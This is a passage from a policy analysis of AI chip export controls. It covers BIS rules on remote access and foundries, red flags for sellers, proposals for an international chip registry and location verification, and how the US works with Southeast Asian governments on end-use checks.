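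The Commission also publishes member states' national control lists, such as the Dutch list for lithography machines, and other member states can then require licences for the same goods, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026). Without that option, a Dutch-controlled machine already in Germany might leave the EU from there without a licence. Germany must still choose to use the option and tell the exporter that a licence is needed.

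The Commission is now evaluating the whole regulation. A public consultation closed on 15 October 2026.

### A group of chip-producing states

The most common proposal is a new regime for the few countries that make advanced chips and the machines used to produce them. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Kevin Wolf, who had run export licensing policy at Commerce under President Obama, and Weinstein proposed that a core group of allies create one in *Authority for Plurilateral Controls and a Multilateral Export Control Regime Are Needed*. Just Security later published a version it called "CoCom 2.0", in which the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan would start with chipmaking equipment and then cover the rest of the supply chain.

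Six governments can meet more easily than 42, and the smaller group would exclude Russia. But it could still deadlock. The Dutch government opposes the MATCH Act, and under CoCom's unanimity rule it could keep any item off the list. No Dutch government is likely to accept majority voting, because it would let the other five restrict ASML.

A treaty would be difficult because the other five governments don't formally recognise Taiwan as a state, but an informal group avoids the problem. The coalition that coordinates export controls on Russia has 39 members, including Taiwan, and they have adopted substantially similar rules. Russia's invasion of Ukraine united them, though, and their views of China differ much more.

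Buyer states such as Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE would have no seat, and they would learn the rules from the countries that sell them chips. Yet the controls depend on data centres in these states, and only their own officials could search the buildings.

### Coordinated national lists

Governments can already coordinate export controls without founding a new body. Those that agree on a control-list entry put it into national law at roughly the same time, an approach officials call "Wassenaar minus one". According to Covington, Britain, France, Spain, Canada and Italy have taken part, but not all of them have adopted the same controls.

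BIS dealt with the uneven adoption in its September 2024 rule. The rule required licences for the new items almost everywhere but exempted countries, item by item, if they had adopted an equivalent control. Exports to a country can therefore be exempt for quantum computers but still need American licences for a chip-related technology. The MATCH Act's test of allied controls could work the same way.

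The method is quick, and each government answers to its own parliament for the rules it adopts. Its weaknesses are that governments don't have to join and no one is responsible for noticing when a member stops enforcing the rules.

### A licensing role for the EU

*Semiconductors*, by the French think tank Institut Montaigne, describes a scenario in which EU member states agree by mid-2027 to a single system, with a new EU body making final decisions on chip exports to China. The think tank presents this as a scenario, not a recommendation. Washington or Beijing would find it harder to pressure such a body than to pressure The Hague alone, and companies would get one answer instead of 27.

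The EU treaties leave national security to the member states. Dutch officials already know ASML's machines and customers, while a new EU body would spend its first years learning about them. Its members would include countries with no chip industry, which might be quicker to refuse sales because they have nothing to lose, or to bargain them away for something else they want.

### An international chip registry

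Other proposals would track the chips themselves. In May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for the most advanced AI projects, and said that tracking computing power and energy use could help. In a 2023 paper on verifying rules for AI training, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed monitoring the chip supply chain so that nobody could secretly assemble a large stock.

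A registry could track the server from Taiwan. Nvidia would report the serial numbers of the server's eight H200s, the server maker would report the sale, and the operator in Singapore would confirm that the chips arrived and, each year, that they are still there. If the operator stopped confirming, or a serial number turned up in another country, the registry would alert Singapore and the United States. At present BIS, Taiwan's government and the companies each hold only part of this record.

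An international registry suits chips better than uranium in one respect, because a handful of factories make nearly all advanced chips and can count them. But the registry would cover only what its members report. Before 1991 the IAEA inspected the nuclear sites Iraq had declared and missed an undeclared weapons programme. The IAEA also refers violations to the UN Security Council, where China and Russia have vetoes. If a chip registry did the same, China could veto penalties on a Chinese buyer.

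Companies would object to sharing their customer lists. When Commerce asked chipmakers for supply-chain data in 2021, TSMC answered but withheld details of individual customers. Treaty rules can address this objection. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention enter commercial plants under rules that protect trade secrets. The registry could also store serial numbers and locations and leave prices and contracts with the companies.

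### Which jobs to hand over

| Body | Job it could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar | Maintain a common baseline for 42 countries | Any member can block a new entry |
| Group of chip-producing states | Agree on entries for chips and machines; share refusals | Each member protects its own toolmakers |
| European Commission | Turn agreed entries into law in 27 countries | National authorities hold the exporters' files |
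| Chip registry | Match serial numbers and report missing chips | Can't enter a building without the host's consent |

Multilateral bodies should not decide export licences. A committee of governments would have to judge the buyer from files that the exporter had sent to only one of them, and the governments would end up negotiating over each disputed sale. CoCom, the Western allies' Cold War export control committee, could decide on licences because its members agreed on the adversary and the Soviet bloc bought little, but Chinese companies buy a large share of the chipmaking machines that Dutch and Japanese companies make.

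The group of producers could avoid most deadlocks by letting each entry take effect once all the countries that make the item agree. An entry for EUV machines would then need the agreement of the Netherlands, and of Germany if it covered the lenses. One for etching tools would mainly need the agreement of the United States and Japan. Members that don't make an item couldn't block its entry, but those with the most to lose still could. The group should also copy the EU's rule on refusals, so that Japan would have to consult the United States before licensing a sale that BIS had refused.

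The registry should publish its entries, as Wassenaar does, and let the governments of Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE comment on drafts. It could begin with those three countries because the United States can offer them fewer licence requirements in return for controls that work, as CoCom once offered Sweden and Switzerland.

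## What chipmakers, foundries and cloud companies should check

Existing export controls depend on companies to report their sales truthfully, as an international chip registry would, because companies see designs, orders and customer accounts before officials do. BIS's *Know your customer guidance* describes industry as a "front line of defense" against illegal exports.

Companies also earn money from the sales they are supposed to question. Customers with headquarters in China accounted for $7.9 billion of Nvidia's revenue, about 8%, in the three months to 26 July 2026, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang's Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). That figure includes goods that need no licence, such as gaming chips, so stricter checks would have put only part of it at risk. But a seller that turns away a suspicious buyer may lose the order to a competitor that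 asks fewer questions, so careful companies benefit when the same duties bind everyone.

### Red flags for chip and server sellers

BIS lets a seller rely on what a customer says unless a "red flag", a sign that something may be wrong, requires it to check. The seller should then ask for an explanation, and may go ahead if the answer is satisfactory. Otherwise it should drop the sale or send BIS the information, usually as a licence application, and wait. A seller that ships anyway risks being found to have had "knowledge" of a violation.

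BIS also warns companies not to "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to stop customers from discussing where the goods will end up. It usually treats self-blinding as an aggravating factor when setting penalties. But for a long time, sellers that asked few questions were often safer than those that asked many, because investigators had to show what a seller knew or had deliberately avoided learning.

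On 13 May 2025 BIS published new red flags for AI chips. Arnold & Porter's *Rescind And Replace* (2025) lists several:

- The customer bought no advanced AI chips before October 2022, or bought far more afterwards.
- The customer gives only a residential address, but the order is too large for personal use.
- Nobody will say where the chips will finally be installed.
- The customer is evasive about where its headquarters or parent company is.
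- Its address matches or resembles that of a company on a US screening list.

The October 2022 test is weak unless combined with the others. ChatGPT appeared a month later and set off a worldwide rush to build AI data centres, so most legitimate new operators fail the test too. For example, a two-year-old company that also has no known parent and no installation address deserves a visit before a supplier ships it 500 servers.

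BIS also warned sellers that supplying cloud companies that train AI models for customers headquartered in China raises a red flag for weapons or military-intelligence use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. This warning about rented computing power came 18 months before the remote-access rule. But sellers needed a licence on this ground only if they knew of a weapons or military-intelligence use, so a Chinese company training a shopping assistant would not have triggered the requirement.

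An "is informed" letter removes doubt about what a seller knows. In August 2022 BIS told Nvidia by letter that its A100 and H100 chips needed a licence for China, six weeks before it published general rules. WilmerHale explains that the November 2026 rule lets BIS give such notice about data centres too, either by letter or by amending the EAR. A letter works quickly when officials have a specific suspicion, but it can't replace the seller's own checks on buyers that officials have never heard of.

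Nvidia's internal controls include a private "no sell" list, inspections of customers' sites and, since the scandal, a board committee on export compliance. Nvidia says it added Megaspeed to the list voluntarily, but it did so a month after Commerce investigators had asked about the company, which suggests that it acted on the government's suspicion rather than its own checks. Nvidia also sells largely through server makers and distributors, so its compliance staff often know a buyer only through a partner that also wants the sale. The new committee will help most if those staff can stop a shipment without the sales department's consent and report directly to the board.

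### How TSMC-made chips reached Huawei

TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, when American rules barred it from doing so. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, one of Huawei's AI chips, and found a processor that TSMC had made. TSMC informed the US government and stopped shipping to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the processor. Sophgo said it had never done business with Huawei.

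The following month Commerce sent TSMC an "is informed" letter that restricted advanced AI chips for Chinese customers, and in January 2025 BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List. Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS reported in 2025 that, according to government officials, TSMC had made more than 2 million of these processors. The order had gone through TSMC's own plants, but it was exposed only when outsiders took apart a finished product.

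TSMC didn't necessarily know who the real customer was. A foundry receives the physical layout of a chip, so it can measure the chip's size and see where memory will connect. It depends on the designer to say how fast the chip will run and who will buy it. Sophgo had a plausible business of its own and was paying for a large order. Still, what TSMC knew should have raised questions, because few Chinese companies had a use for that many large AI processors.

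### Which chip designers a foundry can trust

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its foundry due-diligence rule in January 2025. It said that members of the public had asked for additional procedures. Foundries had some reason to want them, because it is easier to defend having followed a set procedure than having made a judgement about a customer.

Because the rule presumes that an advanced processor is a controlled data-centre chip, the foundry starts by measuring the chip's area. TSMC's 7-nanometre process, which makes chips of this class, fits roughly 90 million transistors into a square millimetre, so a processor larger than about 330 square millimetres exceeds the 30-billion-transistor limit. Huawei's Ascend processors are well above that size, so the rule would have led TSMC to treat Sophgo's order as a controlled chip regardless of its datasheet.

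Approved and authorised designers can overcome the presumption by vouching for a chip's performance. An approved designer has applied to BIS and passed its vetting. An authorised designer hasn't yet passed but has its headquarters in Taiwan or a trusted partner country (Country Groups A:1 and A:5). In April 2026 BIS extended the deadline for applying for approved status to 31 December 2026, after which applicants may count as authorised for 180 days.

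The November 2026 rule removed two of the ways to overcome the presumption for designers in countries of concern and in the five countries with a high risk of diversion, according to The National Law Review. These designers now generally need approved or authorised status. The foundry has to check both where the designer is and where its ultimate parent has its headquarters.

A Singapore start-up that designs a camera chip with 8 billion transistors for a 7-nanometre process, for example, now appears to need BIS approval, although the chip couldn't train a large AI model. Before November, the low transistor count could have cleared the chip, but a company from Singapore can't be authorised. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for designers in Israel, which has a large chip-design industry, unless they already have approval.

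BIS has reason to distrust small chips from unfamiliar designers. A designer can divide a large processor into four pieces of 12 billion transistors each, and a packaging company can join them into one product with 48 billion. The 2025 rule dealt with this partly by relying on packaging companies that BIS had approved. Requiring every designer in these countries to have approval prevents this more firmly, but it also makes the control depend on how quickly BIS makes decisions. BIS should set itself a short deadline for reviewing designers whose chips are plainly too small to matter, because a start-up can't wait long to release its first product.

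### What data centres must find out about their customers

Before November 2026, BIS imposed checks on foreign data centres mainly through individual deals. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) notes that the administration applied many of the Diffusion Rule's customer-check requirements country by country or case by case, while refusing to enforce the rule itself. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) makes such checks a general requirement. It requires data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters to examine their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership by persons in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country.

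A seller must now collect information about how the data centre checks its own customers and be able to give it to BIS. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the seller is presumed to have "knowledge" that the chips are going to a prohibited use, unless it resolves the doubt before shipping. The National Law Review describes this as silence counting against the seller. This is the rule's best feature, because sellers no longer gain an advantage by not asking, and operators that won't identify their customers may be unable to find a supplier.

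The ownership check is wider than the licence requirement. Suppose local founders own 60% of a Singapore software company and a Chinese fund owns the other 40%. The data centre operator has to identify the fund, but the shareholding alone doesn't trigger the licence requirement, because the customer's headquarters and ultimate parent aren't Chinese. The fund's stake does give the operator a reason to ask who makes the decisions. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes a broader trigger, which includes companies that Chinese persons own or control. BIS should quickly clarify which test applies, because many technology companies have some Chinese investors.

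Operators also have to check which companies their customers serve. The rule covers a customer outside the listed countries that trains a model for a company inside them, helps to train one, or provides one to it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). On that reading, an operator might need a licence to rent 1,000 H200s in Malaysia to a French developer that provides its model to a Chinese carmaker.

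An operator can see the account, the payments, the number of chips in use and roughly how hard they are working. It usually can't tell whom a model is for, especially if the customer encrypts its data, so it has to rely on the customer's written declaration. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to prohibit resale and restricted use by contract, and to reserve the right to audit, suspend or cut off a customer. A false declaration would then at least give the operator grounds to end the contract.

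### Counting to 12 million

An H100, the chip that preceded the H200, has the same TPP of 15,832. The threshold of 12 million therefore falls between 757 and 758 chips:

757 × 15,832 = 11,984,824 and 758 × 15,832 = 12,000,656.

Eight-chip servers of this type draw up to about 10 kilowatts each, so the 95 servers needed to cross the threshold use about one megawatt before cooling. The May 2025 guidance focused sellers on data centres above 10 megawatts, but they now have to look closely at sites a tenth of that size.

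Suppose an operator has one site in Johor, Malaysia, and another in Singapore. Restricted customers can use 50 eight-chip servers (6,332,800 TPP) in Johor and 48 (6,079,488 TPP) in Singapore, for a total of 12,412,288 TPP. The sites count as linked if they are networked so that they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system.

| Who uses the servers | Linked sites? | Total that counts | Licence needed? |
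|---|---|---|---|
| One Chinese-owned company uses both sites | Yes | 12,412,288 | Yes |
| One Chinese-owned company uses both sites | No | 6,332,800 and 6,079,488, separately | No |
| A Chinese-owned company uses Johor; a Thai company uses Singapore to train a model for it | Yes | 12,412,288 | Yes, if the operator or seller has "knowledge" |
| Two unrelated Chinese-owned companies use one site each | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |

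"Chinese-owned" here means that the ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds the rule unclear on whether an operator must add up what separate restricted customers use. The answer matters a lot to a large cloud company, which could have dozens of small Chinese customers and no big one.

Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves restricted customers from the rest. This is sensible legal advice, and it also shows how to stay under the limit. A Chinese company could go further and rent 757 chips from each of ten unconnected operators, which would give it 7,570 chips without any operator seeing the total. The sites would probably count as linked if the company joined them into one cluster to train a model. But it could run a finished model without joining them, because each site can serve a share of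 the users.

The threshold also ignores how long a customer rents the chips. A customer can rent 757 H100s for a year without exceeding it, but not 800 for a week. Each chip peaks at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so at 40% efficiency 757 of them could perform about 9 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, a little under a tenth of the 10²⁶ at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. The limit therefore restricts one customer at one site fairly tightly. Its main weakness is that nobody adds up a customer's chips across sites.

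### Notices, monthly reports and the February deadline

A seller that ships chips without a licence must warn the recipient in writing that a later change to restricted use will need BIS's permission. Whoever makes the change, whether the owner, the operator or someone else, must then get the licence. The notice makes it hard for an operator to claim later that it didn't know the rule. But the seller can't see what happens after delivery, so the operator has to set up an alarm in its own allocation system that goes off well before a customer reaches 757 chips.

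Sellers that use the exemption for American-owned recipients in the five high-risk countries must report to BIS by the first business day of the following month. Each report must give the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. The first reports were due on 1 December 2026, only 12 days after the rule took effect, as Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) points out.

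The National Law Review's list of the report's contents doesn't include serial numbers or the names of those who rent the computing power. BIS will therefore learn that 4,000 chips went to an American company's site in Malaysia, but not which 4,000 chips they were. Sellers already record serial numbers for warranties, so adding them to the report would cost little and would let an inspector match it to the chips in the racks.

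Data centres that were already serving restricted customers above the threshold must hold a licence by 17 February 2027. Applying by then isn't enough. The rule gives operators 90 days to obtain a licence, but the government can take that long to decide a disputed application. An operator that applies on 7 December could therefore wait until 7 March, after the deadline, even if BIS never paused the review period. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) lists, among the questions the rule leaves unanswered, what happens to operators that apply but get no licence in time.

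Some operators also have a reason not to apply, because BIS claims that an older control already covered some of these rentals, and applying may amount to admitting a past violation. Katten recommends consulting a lawyer before making a voluntary disclosure. BIS would probably get more applications, and a better picture of the market, if it let operators that apply promptly continue their rentals until it decides, and promised not to penalise rentals that its own 2009 and 2014 advice appeared to allow. Operators that hid who their customers were shouldn't get that protection.

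Even the exception for recommender systems is uncertain. The regulation grants the exception if the supplier files details with BIS, but Katten notes that the rule's introduction gives operators of these systems 90 days and then requires a licence. An operator whose only large Chinese customer is a video app can't tell from the text whether it has a February deadline.

### Chips that report their location

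The Chip Security Act, one of the three bills negotiators have cleared for the defence act, would add a check that depends less on the buyer's honesty. As Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, the bill gave Commerce 180 days to require a way of verifying the location of advanced chips before export. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had left its authorised location or that someone had tampered with it. The final version could differ.

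In a 2024 paper, Asher Brass and Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy described a practical way to check where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a random message. The chip signs it with a secret key that only it holds and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of the round trip. If a server in Singapore gets a valid reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres. The nearest part of China's mainland or Hainan island is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least about 20 milliseconds.

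A slow reply proves little about a server's location, because congestion can delay a message even from the next building. Timing is also less useful near a border. Hanoi is under 200 kilometres from China, so a server there would have to reply within about a millisecond to show that it isn't in China. Software that reports a server's internet address is easier to install, but a smuggler can fake the address with a relay. Timing is harder to fake, because a relay can't make a signal travel faster than light.

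Public evidence from trials is limited and comes mostly from companies tracking their own equipment. Reuters reported in 2025 that Google already tracked the location of AI chips in its data centres. That December, Nvidia confirmed that it was building optional software to let customers monitor their chips, including their location. These examples show that location tracking works when the owner cooperates, but they provide little evidence about whether it works when the owner wants to deceive.

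Such an owner could disconnect the chips from the internet or try to extract the secret key. In October 2025 researchers, including some at Georgia Tech and Purdue, extracted signing keys from Intel and AMD server processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Those were general-purpose processors, not AI chips, but the attack shows how much someone with physical access can do. The best defense against disconnection is a rule that treats an unresponsive chip as a red flag and stops the owner's next delivery.

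Nvidia objects mainly to control over chips after sale. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that chips should have no kill switches or back doors, because hackers and hostile states could exploit them. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to reassure customers. China's internet regulator had summoned the company days earlier over suspected back doors in the H20, and foreign buyers who suspect that American chips are being used to spy on them may prefer Huawei's.

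The objection is strong against a remote off switch but much weaker against a location check, which needs only a signed reply and doesn't have to reveal what the chip is computing. Congress could narrow the disagreement by stating in the act that it doesn't authorise remote disabling. The 180-day timetable is a more practical problem because a new chip takes years to design. Within six months, Nvidia could only add software to chips that already have suitable keys, and older chips might need an exemption.

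A location check would catch smuggling but not renting, since a rented chip never moves. The customer checks in the remote-access rule cover renting but can miss smuggling, because an operator with flawless customer records can still secretly sell some of its servers.

### Penalties, audits and voluntary programmes

Duties backed by penalties apply to all companies, which protects careful ones from losing sales to careless ones. They work less well when violations are hard to detect, and they encourage companies to collect paperwork that will look good to an investigator. Companies may also refuse harmless customers to be safe. Under money-laundering rules, banks have closed the accounts of charities and money-transfer firms because checking them cost more than the accounts earned. A cloud company could similarly turn away every customer with a Chinese founder.

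Outside audits could make the paperwork more reliable. Licences for H200 sales to China already require testing by a third party in the United States and safeguards against unauthorised remote access, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Auditing a data centre's customers is harder than testing a chip, which a laboratory can do in an afternoon. But an auditor can read the accounts and tell the seller whether the checks are sound without sharing the customer list. Operators would welcome that privacy, because a chip seller may also supply or invest in their competitors.

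The usual flaw in audits is that the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. BIS could approve and assign the auditors, with the operator still paying. Dechert advises lenders that finance data centres to examine operators' ownership and tenants and to demand information when either changes. Lenders have a motive for these checks that chip sellers lack, because a lender loses money if BIS cuts off the borrower's chips.

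Voluntary programmes are the quickest to start but also the easiest to abandon. Nvidia can add a customer to its "no sell" list in a day and remove it just as fast, and nobody outside the company would know. The owners who install optional location software will mostly be those with nothing to hide. Voluntary programmes are most useful for testing a method before the government requires it, as Nvidia's location software could do for the Chip Security Act.

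### What the checks cost

In *Mind the Gap*, written for CSIS, Ryan Powers (2026) argues that Commerce is emphasising enforcement while engaging less with industry, and sets out four steps to keep compliance manageable for exporters. This combination is hardest on small companies, such as regional server distributors, which need BIS staff to explain unclear rules that a large chipmaker can pay lawyers to interpret.

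Much of the cost is also the same whatever the size of the sale. The 12 million threshold applies to what the data centre provides, not what the seller ships, and the rule has no exception for small orders, so someone selling ten servers needs the same information about the data centre as someone selling a thousand. If investigating an unfamiliar operator costs $50,000, that is 1.7% of a $3 million order for ten servers, enough to take much of a distributor's profit, but only 0.005% of a $1 billion order. Small distributors may leave the business or, worse, skip the checks.

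BIS could reduce this cost without weakening the rule by publishing a list of data centres whose customer checks have passed an approved audit, as it already does with the names of approved chip designers. A small seller could then look up the operator, confirm the delivery address and keep a record. The operator would pay for one audit a year instead of answering each supplier separately. BIS could remove a data centre from the list if its chips stopped responding or its customers were not who the operator had said they were.

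## Checking chips abroad with the governments that host them

Customer files and audits describe where servers are supposed to be, but someone has to visit to check that they are there. An export control agency can do that abroad only with the host government's help. BIS calls such a visit an end-use check. The host government has its own laws, and often wants the data centre to do well for its own reasons.

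### What a US officer can do abroad

International law lets a state make rules about some conduct abroad, but its officers can't enforce those rules in another country without that country's consent. BIS's export control officers work from American embassies and consulates. An officer visiting a data centre in Malaysia can ask to see the servers, compare their serial numbers with the exporter's records, read the delivery papers and interview the staff. The officer can't search a locked room, seize a server, demand documents or arrest anyone.

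BIS can make inspections a condition of the licence, so that the buyer agrees to them in advance, but the host government can still keep the officer out. BIS's main leverage is that it can refuse the buyer's next shipment, wherever the buyer is.

### From request to result

BIS makes pre-licence checks before it decides an application and post-shipment verifications after the goods arrive. Both follow roughly the same steps:

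1. Analysts in Washington pick a target from licence applications, shipping records or tips. A new company that orders more servers than it could house is an obvious candidate.
2. BIS sends the request to the officer for that region, or to a team of agents who travel from the United States.
3. The officer notifies the host government, if the two countries have agreed on that, and arranges the visit.
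4. The officer inspects the goods and records and questions the buyer.
5. The officer reports whether the buyer and the use match what the exporter told BIS, or whether the visit left the question open.

Under a 2004 understanding, BIS sends its requests for checks in China to the Chinese Ministry of Commerce, which arranges the visits and accompanies the American officer. BIS can't carry out a check unless the ministry schedules the visit.

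In October 2022 BIS responded to host governments' delays with a policy based on two 60-day periods. Suppose it asks on 1 March 2027 to inspect a company's servers and the host government prevents the visit. After 30 April BIS can start adding the company to its Unverified List, which names buyers whose reliability BIS couldn't confirm. Sellers can't use licence exceptions for these buyers, and need a signed statement from them even for goods that require no licence. If the government still blocks the check 60 days after the listing, BIS can start moving the company to the Entity List.

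The policy had some early success. In December 2022 BIS took 25 Chinese companies off the Unverified List after completing checks on them with the cooperation of China's commerce ministry. It moved nine Russian companies from that list to the Entity List because the Russian government had prevented checks. The threat of listing seems to work when a government wants its companies to keep trading with the United States. For AI chips, the Unverified List adds little because the buyer usually needs a licence already, so the Entity List is the more serious threat.

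### How many officers and how many checks

BIS made roughly 1,500 end-use checks worldwide in fiscal year 2023, up from about 1,150 the year before. It had about a dozen export control officers abroad, in cities including Beijing, Hong Kong, Taipei, Singapore, New Delhi, Dubai, Istanbul, Frankfurt and Helsinki. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, reported in 2023 that a single officer covered all of Southeast Asia. BIS has since received more money for enforcement, so it may have added officers.

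If each officer had made an equal share of the 1,500 checks, the one in Singapore would have made about 125, or one every two working days. The real number was probably lower, because travelling agents make some of the checks. The checks cover every kind of controlled product, from aircraft parts to laboratory equipment, and only some concern AI chips.

One officer can still learn a lot from a single visit by checking servers at random. Suppose an operator should have 500 servers and has secretly sold 50. If an inspector picks 30 serial numbers at random from the exporter's list and asks to see those machines, there is about a 96% chance that at least one will be missing. If the operator has sold only five, the chance is about 27%. Random checks therefore detect large diversions well and small ones poorly, which is a reasonable compromise for a short-staffed agency.

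The inspector has to choose which machines to sample and has to check more than their labels. American prosecutors alleged in March 2026 that smugglers had set up dummy servers to get past inspections. An inspector can guard against that by having the operator switch on each sampled machine and reading the serial numbers from the chips electronically.

Like a location check, even a perfect count can't show who has been renting the chips.

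### What the host governments' own laws cover

Host governments can search buildings and demand records, but only to enforce their own laws. The table compares five of them.

| | Main law on sensitive exports | What it covers | US licence review for AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Strategic Goods (Control) Act, 2002 | Listed goods, and others linked to weapons of mass destruction | Case by case |
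| Malaysia | Strategic Trade Act, 2010 | The same, plus a permit for US AI chips since July 2025 | Case by case |
| Thailand | Trade controls act of 2019 | Goods linked to weapons of mass destruction | Case by case |
| Indonesia | No general law | Separate customs, nuclear and chemical rules | Case by case |
| United Arab Emirates | Non-proliferation law of 2021 | Listed goods, and others linked to weapons of mass destruction | Presumption of approval |

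None of these laws was written with rented computing power in mind, and most of them apply only when something crosses a border.

**Singapore** carries out UN sanctions and controls goods on lists drawn largely from the international export control regimes. It doesn't enforce controls that another country adopts alone. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong repeated this in November 2026 but promised firm action against businesses that use Singapore to get around such controls, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Singapore can still adopt controls of its own, as it did against Russia in 2022.

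Singapore's police have used another tool, the law on fraud. In February 2025 prosecutors charged two Singaporeans and a Chinese national with deceiving the server makers Dell and Supermicro about who would end up with their servers. The transactions were worth about $390 million, and the offence carries up to 20 years in prison. The home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said the servers had gone from Singapore to Malaysia, and that investigators didn't yet know whether Malaysia was their final destination.

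A Singapore court can hear a fraud charge without applying American export law, but the charge requires a lie. If the seller never asks where the servers are going, the buyer may not have made a false statement. The customer checks that BIS now demands could therefore help Singapore's police as well as BIS, because each check produces a written answer that a prosecutor can compare with the facts.

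Singapore's main difficulty was getting evidence from abroad. The Ministry of Home Affairs began investigating Megaspeed in February 2025 and learned only in June that BIS was interested too, although Commerce had opened its own inquiry the year before. The ministry asked the United States and the destination countries for records it needed to check what the companies had told it. AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026) reports that Supermicro gave Singapore very little help. The ministry also complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI had given little help, according to HeadTopics' *Singapore Assesses Impact of New US AI Chip Export Rules*. Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, declined to speculate about their reasons, but the US agencies may have been protecting a criminal case of their own.

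Malaysia has gone further in writing rules for AI chips. On 14 July 2025 its trade ministry announced that anyone exporting American high-performance AI chips, or moving them through Malaysia, needs a permit under the Strategic Trade Act. It also reminded companies that they must give 30 days' notice before shipping even an unlisted item if they know or reasonably suspect that someone will misuse it. Nvidia's chips are mostly made in Taiwan, so the permit rule would have little effect unless the ministry's phrase "of US origin" covers chips designed in America.

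The permit rule covers only chips that leave Malaysia. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives and trained AI models there on about 300 rented servers. If these were eight-chip H100 servers, their aggregate TPP was about 38 million, more than three times the threshold in BIS's new remote-access rule. The chips never left Malaysia, and it was hard to see which Malaysian law the engineers had broken.

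In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use (The Vanguard USA, 2026). Officials could compare the two figures to look for missing servers. An operator that imports 500 eight-chip servers should need up to 5 megawatts before cooling. If its site never draws more than 1 megawatt, officials have good reason to ask where the other servers are. The gap could have an innocent explanation, such as servers still in their boxes, and a smuggler could hide it by running other machines. Officials also can't tell from power use who the customers are.

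Thailand and Indonesia have fewer legal tools for checking chips. Thailand's 2019 act is aimed at weapons of mass destruction, which makes it awkward to use against a company that trains chatbots. Indonesia has no general export control law to amend. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Shanghai company INF Tech was using about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in a Jakarta data centre. If each chip has a TPP of 36,000, the figure The National Law Review gives for the B200, the total is about 83 million, or nearly seven times the new threshold. The UAE has a licensing office and a modern law, but its terms with Washington rest mainly on the AI agreement the two governments negotiated.

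### The licence requirement for five countries

Since 19 November 2026, BIS has required a licence to send advanced computing items to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, because it considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. WilmerHale notes that the requirement depends on the destination and applies regardless of how the chips are used. A Singapore university with no Chinese users still needs a licence for a single H200 server.

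Singapore distributors must also get their own BIS licence before reselling servers locally or to one of the other four countries, according to The Business Times' *The opportunity for Singapore in tighter export controls*. Shipments already on their way when the rule appeared do not need the new licence if they arrive within 30 days, by 19 December.

Recipients with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this licence as long as the supplier files monthly reports. Microsoft could order 6,000 H200s for a data centre in Singapore without the licence, while a Singapore telecoms company would need it to order 60 for its own customers. The separate limit on computing power for Chinese companies applies to both.

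One argument for the exemption is that the US government can subpoena and fine an American parent company at home, which makes an inspection abroad less necessary. But the exemption depends on the recipient's nationality, not its record, so a careful local operator cannot earn the same treatment. HeadTopics describes the result as a two-tier environment that favours Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

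BIS will review the applications case by case. ANI's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries* reports that BIS will consider how effective each country's export controls are and how well the country coordinates with it on enforcement. In principle, a government can therefore improve its companies' chances of approval by cooperating.

The five countries still face stricter licensing rules than some countries that do less. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that BIS presumes it will approve licences for the UAE and for Country Groups D:1 and D:4, which cover much of the Middle East and Central Asia, unless the parties are from an arms-embargoed country or Macau. Transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities in the UAE need no licence, according to Holland & Knight. Singapore has inspected a site with BIS and prosecuted people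 for lying to American server makers, yet its companies get only case-by-case review.

BIS can use the volume of trade to justify the difference. According to 2025 figures cited by HeadTopics, Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales, but only about 1% of the chips were in use there. Wong's explanation is that most chips sold through Singapore go straight to their final destinations without entering the country. That makes it less likely that chips are disappearing in Singapore, but it gives BIS more reason to look closely at the distributors there. An inspector in Singapore can examine their invoices, but the servers may be in a warehouse in another country.

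### How the governments responded

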